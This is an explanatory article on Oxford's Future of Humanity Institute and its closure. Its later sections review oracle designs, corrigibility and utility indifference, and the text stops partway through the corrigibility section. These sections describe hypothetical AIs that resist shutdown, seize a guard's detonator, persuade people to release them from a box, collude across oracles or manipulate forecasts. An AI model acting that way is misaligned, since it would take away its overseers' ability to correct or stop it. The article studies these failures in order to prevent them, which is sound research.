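# The closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and what became of its AI alignment research

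## The institute, its alignment researchers and how it closed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford from 2005 to 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it and led it until it closed. Its researchers came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science, economics and several other fields. They studied humanity's long-term prospects, including what might cause human extinction, what technology could eventually make possible, and how to reason about events that have never happened. Artificial intelligence became central to this work from about 2011, and FHI became one of the first places to employ people on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its builders and users actually want. From 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, stopped it from hiring and raising money. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

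### The terms alignment researchers use

Most of the early alignment work at FHI was about agents. An agent is anything that picks actions in response to what it observes, whether that is a chess program, a warehouse robot or a person. The rule that takes it from observations to actions is its policy. To fix what counts as doing well, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each step the agent takes. (Philosophers and economists more often speak of a utility function, which gives a number to a whole outcome. For most purposes the two do the same job: the agent tries to make the number as high as possible.)

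Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a good policy by trial and error. The system acts and collects reward, and a training algorithm then changes the policy so that whatever led to more reward becomes more likely next time. Written out, the training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

where E is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows π, R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ at the second and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

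That expression contains nothing about the designer's intentions. Suppose a warehouse robot gets one point for every parcel it scans, because its owners want the parcels sorted. Scanning the same parcel all day earns more points than sorting does. A robot that learns to do this has found a very good policy for its reward function, so it has not malfunctioned. Alignment researchers worry about the same gap between reward and intention in far more capable systems, where the high-scoring policy might be one that nobody thought of and nobody can easily stop.

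Two general claims sharpened the worry. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report (Sandberg, 2024), lists both among the ideas that FHI formalized. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals give an agent reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and staying switched on. The parcel robot, for example, has a reason to stay on even though it doesn't fear death, because it can't scan anything when it is off.

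A language model starts out as something different, a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by predicting repeatedly. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on people's judgements of its answers. According to the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), Jan Leike helped create this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, after a period at FHI. But much of FHI's alignment research came before language models could do very much, and the researchers had agents with explicit goals in mind.

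### From human enhancement to AI

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it funded Bostrom's institute, FHI, for its first three years. Bostrom had three salaried researchers at first, including Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who arrived in January 2006 and stayed until the closure. They spent much of those years on the ethics of human enhancement, partly out of interest and partly because the European Union was paying for a project on it. Sandberg openly says that some of the early output existed to satisfy grants and to look respectable to the philosophers around them.

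FHI's turn to AI grew out of a book Bostrom began in 2009 on existential risks, which are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became its own book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011. By Sandberg's dating, it hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher that year and Daniel Dewey in 2012, although Armstrong's first FHI report on the subject is dated 2010, before he took the job. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, also joined in 2011. AI practitioners at the time often doubted that AI safety had any real science in it, and FHI members began publishing at AI conferences partly to answer them.

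FHI's funding grew after *Superintelligence* was published. By Sandberg's figures, its three main sources up to 2016 (Martin's school at Oxford, the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors) gave a little over £4 million in total. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. FHI opened a governance programme, built up a team on biological risks and started a Research Scholars Programme that gave young researchers two years to explore. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, besides interns, summer fellows and visitors, and a floor plan from October 2019 shows its offices at their fullest.

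A large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Sandberg says this was because the faculty had too few administrators to process the hiring that the money was for, and later stopped the hiring altogether. So in its last years FHI was short of people even though it had money to hire them.

### The freeze and the closure

Some staff saw the closure coming. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) describes a shared document from 2019 in which staff listed threats to the institute's existence and voted on them. Many listed some form of administrative trouble with the university, and a few listed a hiring freeze.

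According to the closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, the faculty imposed the freeze on fundraising and hiring "starting in 2020". Ough dates it more specifically to late 2020 and adds that FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions. The freeze still stopped Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher who had led a project forecasting the first wave of COVID-19, from extending it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. Philanthropists offered to pay, but accepting the grant turned out to be too difficult for the university, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers.

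FHI asked Open Philanthropy to put the case for more autonomy to the university's vice-chancellor. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. In 2021 the governance team left the university and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. That August, Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had designed and led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in a letter to Bostrom, which he also shared with staff and some of FHI's allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management, saying that Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with his staff, and prioritised his own research over the institute's relations with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but told Ough that it had set back FHI's dealings with the administration by about a year.

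Tanya Singh left in June 2022 after five years in senior operations roles. By then, FHI's headcount had returned to its 2017 level. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

In January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to publish it. In it he asserted that black people are less intelligent than white people and spelled out a racial slur. He published an apology with it, which some of his staff found insensitive. The university suspended him, opened an investigation and forbade him to contact colleagues or do FHI work until it ended. Meanwhile, his staff asked the university what would happen to the institute but made no progress, because that was a matter for the director. In August 2023 a university representative wrote to Bostrom that they did not consider him a racist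 and accepted his apology as sincere, and he returned to work.

Senior staff had been looking for a solution for some time. They considered handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom kept the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the university altogether. None of these plans succeeded, and Ough reports that one reason was that staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed him to return his computer.

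### Why it closed

FHI's own explanation is bureaucracy. Sandberg writes of "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He says one small grant, already approved by both the funder and the university, took 308 emails to reach an account that FHI could spend from. It was also nearly impossible, he writes, to hire a senior person whose discipline belonged to another faculty, or anyone without a conventional academic career. Bostrom told Ough that the faculty and FHI had different cultures. A philosophy faculty, he said, fills a post in ancient philosophy, waits forty years for the holder to retire and fills it again, whereas FHI wanted to change its subjects as the world changed.

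Oxford has said very little about the closure. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision had been difficult and that FHI had made an important contribution. Ough sent the university detailed questions and got a short statement saying that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research and had decided on closure after such a review. The faculty chair declined to talk to him. According to Bostrom, whose account Oxford has not contradicted, the university told him it was closing FHI because it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage it, and said no when he asked whether the 1996 email had played a part.

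Some former FHI staff put much of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that during his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough collected are minor. Staff used Gmail where the university wanted Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. Someone bought a SIM card for a guest and never cancelled it, which left the faculty paying the monthly charge. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, called Bostrom's leadership autocratic and told Ough that his stubbornness, a good quality in a philosopher, made him a poor head for an institute that had to survive politically. She also thinks much of FHI's research was of low quality, a separate criticism that bears on how much was lost when it closed. Niel Bowerman, assistant director from 2015 to 2017, blamed neither side in particular. He said the faculty had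 trouble seeing what FHI contributed because philosophers counted peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI counted ideas that might improve the world.

Sandberg concedes, under the heading "Where we failed", that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to build a lasting relationship with its faculty. He adds that it several times misjudged how its messages would sound to other parts of the university, and that it kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. In a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), he compares Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that outgrew its hole.

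Nearly everyone agrees that FHI, a fast-growing institute larger than the faculty it belonged to and staffed mostly by non-philosophers, needed far more administration than a philosophy faculty could or would supply. They disagree about whether more tact on FHI's side would have changed the outcome. The freeze came before Cotton-Barratt's letter and more than two years before the email, so neither can have caused it, though either may have made the faculty less willing to lift it. Several staff told Ough that relations had worsened when a new faculty chair arrived in 2018, but that was also the year of the £13.3 million and the expansion it made possible. Because the faculty has stayed silent, there is no good way to tell whether the cause was a personal quarrel or administrative overload.

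Ough supports the explanation that FHI lacked tact by comparing it with the Global Priorities Institute, another young institute working on large questions under the same faculty. That institute outlasted FHI, and he describes it as less eccentric and easier for academics to understand. It has since closed too, so the comparison is now weaker evidence. Oxford probably did not simply dislike the subject, because within four months of closing FHI it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab, planned as part of the Faculty of Philosophy, for big-picture thinking about a future with AI. Almost all the detailed testimony comes from people who worked at FHI, which is a reason to be a little cautious about the 308 emails and a little more trusting of what those people admit.

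### Short contracts, and topics that were supposed to leave

Two of FHI's practices mean that not every researcher who left after 2020 was a loss to the freeze.

The first was its contracts. FHI hired people for two or three years at a time, because firing anyone at Oxford is, in Sandberg's words, "basically impossible", and a short contract allowed Bostrom to take a chance on somebody unusual. Sandberg estimates that perhaps 30 per cent were offered an extension when the first contract ran out, so most people would have left within about three years even without a hiring freeze. This worked as long as FHI could replace them. If three out of ten researchers on three-year contracts get an extension, seven newcomers normally replace the seven who leave, but when hiring stops only three researchers remain. In his personal post Sandberg admits that the short contracts were bad for careers and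 "really bit us once we could not hire". Any one person's departure is therefore weak evidence of the freeze's effect. The freeze stopped FHI from hiring a successor who might have picked up the same problem.

FHI also had a habit of giving topics away, in the hope that they would prosper elsewhere. As Sandberg tells it, the institute's stated practice was to find a neglected question, show that progress was possible, attract good people to it and then let it go once others had taken it up. There is some hindsight in this account, since any exit can be described as a plan. By Sandberg's own telling, the governance team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. But FHI was giving topics away well before the trouble started. It wound down its work on human enhancement from about 2010, while academics and the public were still interested, because AI and catastrophic risks looked more important,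 and it later handed its research on insurance models to another Oxford institute.

### Eight lines of alignment research

Eight connected series of papers on AI had a home at FHI, some for a decade and some for only a few years.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied whether a very capable AI system would be safe if it were an oracle, a system that can only answer questions. Armstrong developed utility indifference, a correction to an agent's utility function that leaves it with nothing to gain by causing or preventing its own shutdown. He and colleagues also argued that behaviour alone does not reveal a person's preferences, because the same behaviour fits many different combinations of preferences and mistakes. He later studied model splintering, which is what happens to a goal when the concepts that defined it stop fitting the world, and left the institute to co-found a company that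 would try to solve it.

Drexler questioned whether advanced AI has to be an agent, and proposed many separate AI services, each with a bounded task, instead of one system with its own goal. Researchers at FHI and the AI company DeepMind used causal influence diagrams, graphs that show an agent's decisions, its rewards and the causal links among them, to work out before anyone builds a system what it would have reason to do. Owain Evans first worked on programs that infer what people want, and later, with a group of younger researchers, tested whether language models give true answers. Bostrom, with his colleague Carl Shulman and later the philosopher Robert Long, asked whether a digital mind could be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake.

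## Oracle designs: AI systems that only answer questions

A common first response to the dangers of a very capable AI system is to suggest making it an oracle, which only answers questions and leaves people to decide what to do with the answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea at FHI in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Armstrong covered the same topic more briefly a year later in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, and in 2017 he helped design two oracles that would be useful but could gain nothing by manipulating their readers.

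### Why a sealed box is weak protection

Armstrong's 2013 paper gives two main reasons for preferring an oracle to an AI that acts on its own. The first is that a machine in a sealed room with nothing to move has few ways to gain power, while an AI with access to a factory has many. The second is that people could agree on what they want from an oracle. Libertarians, communists and Kantians would each give an autonomous AI different values, but they would all describe a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong thinks this makes a safe oracle many orders of magnitude easier to specify, though he warns against taking the estimate too literally. The estimate is probably too generous, because even "stay in the box" is hard to write down, as he shows later in the paper. A programmer would have to define what counts as the oracle: the machine, copies of its code,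 slightly altered copies, and any other program that behaves as it would.

A boxed AI can still influence the people who read its answers. Armstrong cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who played a boxed AI and tried to persuade volunteers to release him. Three out of five did, although they stood to receive $10 if they refused. Five conversations are a small sample, but Armstrong only needs them to show that people can be persuaded, since a superintelligent system would be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. Such a system could also provide the design of a useful machine with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to turn it off.

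Armstrong describes precautions that could supplement the box. The oracle's operators could limit its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", or reset it after every run. They could put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie would work only if they all told the same one. They could also ask only questions that people could eventually answer for themselves, and then check a random thousand of the answers. They would have to choose which answers to check after the oracle had given them, because an oracle that could predict the test might be honest only on the questions being checked. Bait, such as extra computing resources left somewhere off limits, might catch a weak system, but a superintelligent one would recognise the trap. Armstrong concludes that people already know fairly well how to build physical restraints, and that the main room for improvement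 is in the oracle's motivations.

### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately assumed the worst about an oracle's motivation. Their oracle maximises reward, and escaping would bring it the highest possible reward. At least one message it could send would lead somebody to release it, so an ordinary oracle would send that message.

Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, can earn reward only for answers that nobody reads. People ask it about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and it chooses an answer o. Usually the machine then shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally, with some small probability, a random device triggers an erasure event, E. When that happens no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true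 value of F to become known, and pays the oracle according to how close it came. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. S is a proper scoring rule, which is a way of marking forecasts that gives the highest average mark to a forecaster who reports the true average of F. A simple example is S = −(F − o)². If F has mean m, the average score is

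−(variance of F) − (m − o)²

and a forecaster who cannot influence F does best by answering m.

The oracle's expected reward is therefore the probability of E multiplied by its average score when E happens, since it gets no reward when people read the answer. When E happens, nobody has seen the answer, so F cannot depend on it. The best answer is then the average value of F when the answer goes unread. The oracle also gains nothing by writing a persuasive message, because if people read it, the episode has already ended with a reward of zero, and if it is erased, nobody reads it.

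Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 invented companies whose customers and investors react to forecasts. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so company 20 makes 6. If people do see it, the profit is 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For company 20 this comes to

profit = 4.2 + 0.6 × forecast

and the choice of forecast matters a good deal:

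| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

Suppose the developers reward an ordinary oracle for the accuracy of the forecasts that people read. It forecasts a profit of 6, and the profit is 7.8. If it forecasts 7.8 next time, the profit is 8.88. The forecasts keep climbing until they reach 10.5, where forecast and profit agree. That forecast is perfectly accurate, but it is self-fulfilling, because publishing it has added 4.5 to the profit.

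The counterfactual oracle answers 6. If the chance of erasure is 1 in 100, an answer of 6 has an expected reward of 0, the maximum, whereas 10.5 has an expected reward of −0.01 × 4.5², or about −0.2. A different chance of erasure would change the size of the penalty, but 6 would still be the best answer. Once people read the forecast, however, the profit is 7.8, so the forecast is wrong about what actually happens, and readers have to work out the effect of publishing it themselves.

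As the algebra predicts, the error of a small neural network trained on this problem fell to zero in the erased cases and stayed above zero in the published ones. The network could only output one number per company, so the experiment provides no evidence about how a persuasive superintelligence would behave.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but allows very few possible answers. Before asking a question, the users list answers they are confident are harmless. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". For a longer one, they can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do damage and permit only messages shorter than that. The oracle would still get more reward by escaping, but the list doesn't include the message that would free it.

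Because people see the answer, the users can base the reward on what happens next. Suppose the list contains n companies and the question is which company's shares will do best over the coming week. If the chosen company comes in at rank r, the reward is

R = (n − r) / (n − 1)

so with five companies the best choice earns 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0. The reward can even depend on opinion. To find out which of several research projects deserves money, a funder can pay for the project the oracle picks and for another chosen at random, and then reward the oracle by how much better its choice seemed to turn out.

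The drawback is that the oracle can only choose from a list of answers. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the users trust messages of up to five bits, which is enough to distinguish 32 answers. An oracle under that limit can pick a project from a list, but it cannot explain its choice or propose a project nobody had thought of, which are the kinds of answers people would most want from a superintelligence.

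Self-fulfilling answers are also a problem here, since naming a company might lead investors to buy its shares. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same even if the oracle stayed silent. The worst questions, in their view, are those that let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

### What the designs depend on

A counterfactual oracle can be useful only if the world will settle the question without its help. Armstrong and O'Rorke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is meaningful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever an erasure happens, so that the automatic system has a result to compare it with. Requests for plans are harder, because a plan that nobody reads won't be carried out, and there may be nothing to score. The design therefore suits forecasts much better than inventions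 or advice, unless the automatic system can judge those by itself.

Using several oracles can undo the protection. If an erasure hides the first oracle's answer and its users then ask a second oracle the same question, the first can anticipate this. It will then forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, so the forecast can be self-fulfilling again. Low-bandwidth oracles could collude. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, or ten bits, and the users trust messages of only five bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half would be harmless alone, but together they could form a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this only when the users can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

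The designs also make strong assumptions about training. The oracle must care only about the reward for the current question, because otherwise a long series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful one. It must also be unable to fool the automatic judge. The oracle learns only from erased answers, which users never see. If one answer in a hundred is erased, a thousand training examples take about 100,000 questions.

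The largest assumption is that training produces a system that maximises R. If the system instead had a goal that depended on what happens after the episode, it would have a reason to give persuasive answers in the 99 cases out of 100 where people read them, and the reward of zero would not deter it. Armstrong had noted in 2013 that it is easier to teach safe behaviour by reinforcement learning than to write it down, but much harder to check what goal the resulting system has. The 2017 designs specify which reward to give, but not how to make sure that a trained system maximises it.

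### Erasure in a model of the world

Koen Holtman, a systems designer in Eindhoven, removed the need to throw real answers away. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives the oracle two models. One describes the world as the system has learned it. The other, called the planning world, is a copy altered so that people always see a blank screen. The oracle works out which answer would best predict the future of the planning world, then displays that answer in the real world.

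Holtman argues that such an oracle would be useful for warnings. People who ask about future risks usually want to prevent them, which would make the forecast false. An oracle rewarded for being right therefore has a reason to avoid any warning that people would act on. An oracle that forecasts the world in which its screen stays blank can describe the danger as it would unfold without a warning.

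This makes the learning system's task harder, because it has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank without any examples in its records. In the original design, random erasures supply those examples. Holtman suggests a partial substitute, which is to use recorded cases where people received an answer to another question that told them nothing about the one at hand. Such an answer would serve the same purpose as a blank screen. That seems reasonable for routine forecasts, but less convincing for an answer so important that its absence would itself change what people did. A second oracle causes the same problem as before, since people in the planning world might consult it when the first one shows them nothing.

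Holtman's design directly continues the Oxford work. He presents it as a variation on the 2017 design and thanks Armstrong for comments on a draft. He draws it with causal influence diagrams, which became a separate line of research.

### Scoring forecasts that people read

If a better scoring rule could keep forecasters honest even when their forecasts influence events, nobody would have to hide any answers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces the worry about oracles influencing what they predict to Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the current term, performative prediction, in the wider field of machine learning in 2020.

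*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world. For instance, a forecast of high inflation may cause inflation by prompting people to buy goods before prices rise. Chan also constructed a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model with audits and two possible outcomes.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked how far this can go in general. One of their examples is a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints a probability p, the real probability becomes

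f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast matches the real probability at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues call such forecasts fixed points and treat them as the honest answers because a reader can rely on them.

In this example, the quadratic scoring rule, one of the standard proper rules, gives honest forecasts of 10 per cent and 90 per cent the same average score of 0.82, so the AI has no reason to prefer the world in which the bank probably survives. A dishonest forecast scores higher. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the real probability rises to 94.6 per cent and the average score to 0.892. The rule gives the highest scores to confident forecasts that come true, so an AI that can make an event nearly certain gains by doing so and then slightly overstating its probability.

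Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond one scoring formula. Under fairly mild mathematical assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In their simulations, errors larger than 5 to 10 per cent were common. If there are only two possible outcomes and a limit on how strongly forecasts influence events, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as they like, but they prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

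Some ways of training do lead to honest forecasts. One is to retrain the forecaster repeatedly on whatever happened after its last forecast, without rewarding it for influencing the result. The climb from 6 to 10.5 in the company example is this kind of process. But the forecaster may then settle on an honest forecast of 90 per cent and cause a bank run, so honesty in this sense isn't enough for safety. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a superhuman oracle would ideally not think about influencing the world at all, and cite the 2017 paper for this. They also cite the 2012 and 2013 papers, which makes their paper a direct continuation of that work, although the four of them worked in Pittsburgh, Berkeley, Toronto and at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

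*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making forecasters compete for a fixed total reward. One forecaster's gain is then the other's loss, so making the world easier to predict for both need not benefit either. Armstrong and O'Rourke had feared that two oracles would collude, but this scheme gives them opposed interests. The paper applies the idea to forecasts of what would follow from each of several actions, which is the information a decision-maker needs. People can check only the forecast for the action they take. An earlier remedy for this was to choose at random among all the actions, including the bad ones.

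### Language models as oracles

Language models gave the oracle debate a concrete case, because their basic training rewards only predicting text. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked how people could safely use a powerful language model if it is fundamentally a predictor. They proposed choosing carefully what it predicts. The prompt serves as a condition, and the model predicts what text would probably follow it. When they gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it continued with a short essay saying that there was no single solution. When they presented the same heading as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote as though it had a solution.

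The method has a weakness that the Oxford papers did not discuss. If someone asks for research far beyond what people could have written, the most likely author of that text is another AI, possibly a hostile one. A good predictor would then write what that AI would have written. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise users to ask only for work that some conceivable group of people could have done. They do not expect the approach to keep arbitrarily capable models safe.

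Self-fulfilling forecasts are also a problem here. A model whose users trade on its stock forecasts might predict a fall, cause a sell-off, and so be right. Hubinger and colleagues worry most that a model that picks its forecasts to be as accurate as possible would favour futures that are easy to predict, and they note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Users would presumably refuse to help bring about a future that looked terrible, but the model would then favour predictable futures that look good to them.

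Ordinary training does not settle whether a language model will reason in this way. The training text was already written, so the model's predictions could not affect it, and the model was never rewarded for taking its influence into account. But as Hubinger and colleagues point out, training also never included a case where the model's prediction should have changed the outcome and did not. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures supply the missing cases. When a forecast that would have moved the company's profit is erased unread, the oracle is rewarded for predicting the profit the company made without it.

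Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model to predict a world in which nobody ever sees its predictions, a remedy close to the counterfactual oracle. But they warn that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that a deceptive AI has taken over. This problem arises because the unread forecast is described to the model as an observation, leaving it to infer the cause. A random erasure has an ordinary cause that is included in the oracle's information, and Holtman's blank screen needs no cause because the designer puts it there. The older designs look better for this purpose, though they assume more control over the system's reasoning than developers have over a language model's.

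The connection to Oxford is partly through shared authorship. Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson co-wrote both *Conditioning Predictive Models* and the scoring-rule paper of the same year, which cites Armstrong's work three times. Armstrong had left FHI by then.

### Scientist AI and LawZero

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Scientist AI consists of a world model, which generates theories that would explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a prominent example of the case for oracles.

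Armstrong and O'Rourke began with an agent that had a dangerous goal and arranged its reward so that the goal did no harm. Bengio and colleagues want to build a system without such a goal. They would train it to explain what it observes and to estimate how probable an answer is, taking its uncertainty into account. That task doesn't depend on what people do after they read the answer. If training succeeded completely, the system would favour one answer over another only because the evidence supported it better, and it would have no reason to seek power or to stay switched on.

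An obvious objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could query it for which of ten actions would most probably make a company rich, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. The combined system would have a goal even though the predictor alone had none. Hubinger and colleagues describe how this can go wrong even when every prediction is honest. In their example, a model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner uses the predictions to pick the action after which the people on camera will look happiest. The planner may well pick an action that makes people look happy without making them happy.

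Defenders of predictors can reply that planning is only one use of them, and that somebody has to build the loop on purpose. Scientist AI is meant to prevent agents from appearing unnoticed during training, which is a different problem from people knowingly assembling one. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail for AI agents that other people build. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was low enough.

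The reply answers the concern about accidental agency but does much less to address misuse, because a good enough predictor would help anyone who wanted to build an agent around it. There is also a problem similar to one with the counterfactual oracle. When the guardrail blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have done harm, so its developers would need another way to check the warnings that matter most.

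As of October 2026, researchers still dispute whether anyone could build such an oracle and keep it isolated. Mattsson and colleagues ask why a system that capable would not act directly or try to change its containment. They cite the 2012 Oxford paper for the view that isolation guarantees little if the system's aims conflict with its users'. They also point out that if one group can build an oracle, others probably can too.

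Their own results concern an oracle that works perfectly. In one game, a treasure lies in one of two places, and a defender and an attacker each search one of them. If both find it, they split it. With no advice, each gets half on average. If the oracle tells only the defender where to look, the defender's average share rises to three quarters. If both can read the answer, each gets half again. In another model, where players have limited computing power, they prove that public advice good enough to give the defender the best strategy in every game also gives the attacker everything needed to work out the best attack. These results concern conflict between users, whereas the early Oxford papers had mostly asked whether an oracle would act against its users.

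The Scientist AI proposal is closer to an independent return to oracle designs than to a continuation of the 2012 paper. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not write it, and it starts from a different idea of what makes an oracle safe. Mattsson and colleagues discuss the two proposals side by side, but the similarity does not show that one came from the other. The one personal link is Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the Scientist AI proposal and had earlier worked with Armstrong on how to infer what people want.

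## Utility indifference: making an agent neutral about being switched off

Like the parcel-scanning robot, most agents that maximise a utility function have a reason to stay switched on, whatever the function rewards. One remedy is to give the agent points for shutting down, but the right number is hard to choose. If shutdown earns less than carrying on, the agent gains by keeping people away from the switch, and if it earns more, the agent gains by flipping the switch itself or behaving so badly that somebody else does. Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, adjusts the points so that shutdown is always worth exactly as much to the agent as carrying on.

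### The guard and the explosives

In the FHI technical report *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard who will blow it up at the first sign of rebellion. This is weak protection against a very intelligent AI, which can plan to seize the explosives, the detonator or the guard. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as a successful rebellion, it would probably leave the explosives alone, since seizing them would complicate its plan and make failure more likely. The guard could then still destroy it.

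The direct way to arrange this is to find the utility the AI gives to rebellion and assign the same number to the explosion. Anyone who could find that number, however, would simply change it to something terrible. Armstrong wanted a method that works on a utility function nobody can read. He therefore let a random event, such as a quantum measurement, decide whether the charge fires, and made it fire with very high probability. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to that moment. Let U₁ be the average utility of those in which the charge fires, and U₀ the average of those in which it fails. If u is the AI's original utility function, the corrected one, v, is

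v = u if the charge fails

v = u − U₁ + U₀ if the charge fires

When the charge fires, the average of v is U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, the same as when it fails. So the AI's earlier decisions do not depend on how likely the charge is to fire, whatever u contains.

Armstrong preferred a quantum event to an ordinary one partly because the AI might otherwise work out in advance that the charge could not fail. U₀ would then be an average over impossible worlds, and computing it would mean dividing zero by zero. He also warned that people cannot sort possible worlds into the right groups by hand, and that leaving this to the AI is risky. An AI that redesigns itself would probably keep the correction, because it would gain nothing by dropping it. But it might defeat the correction's purpose in another way, such as by giving a higher utility to rebellion in worlds where the random event never happens.

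The forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* compares this with giving the AI a false belief that the charge will fail. The false belief would produce the same behaviour, but a superintelligent AI might discover the error and correct it, because it would still prefer to survive. The post also proposes randomly erasing answers, a method the counterfactual oracle later used.

### The 2015 corrigibility paper

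Three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, took up the idea with Armstrong. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. Such a system lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs its safety measures when they break, or at least reports the damage. Any new system it builds must also be corrigible.

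They considered simpler remedies and rejected them. One was to penalise deception. An agent that would gain from misleading its programmers would then have a reason to look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They thought it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even one likely to fail. Another remedy was to leave the agent uncertain about its goal so that it would listen to people. Their counterexample is an agent that knows it should maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would be willing to learn whether people prefer opiates or stimulants, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

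They then studied shutdown in a small test case. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has a normal utility function, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards shutting down in an orderly way. The obvious way to combine them is to use U_S if the programmers press the button and U_N if they don't.

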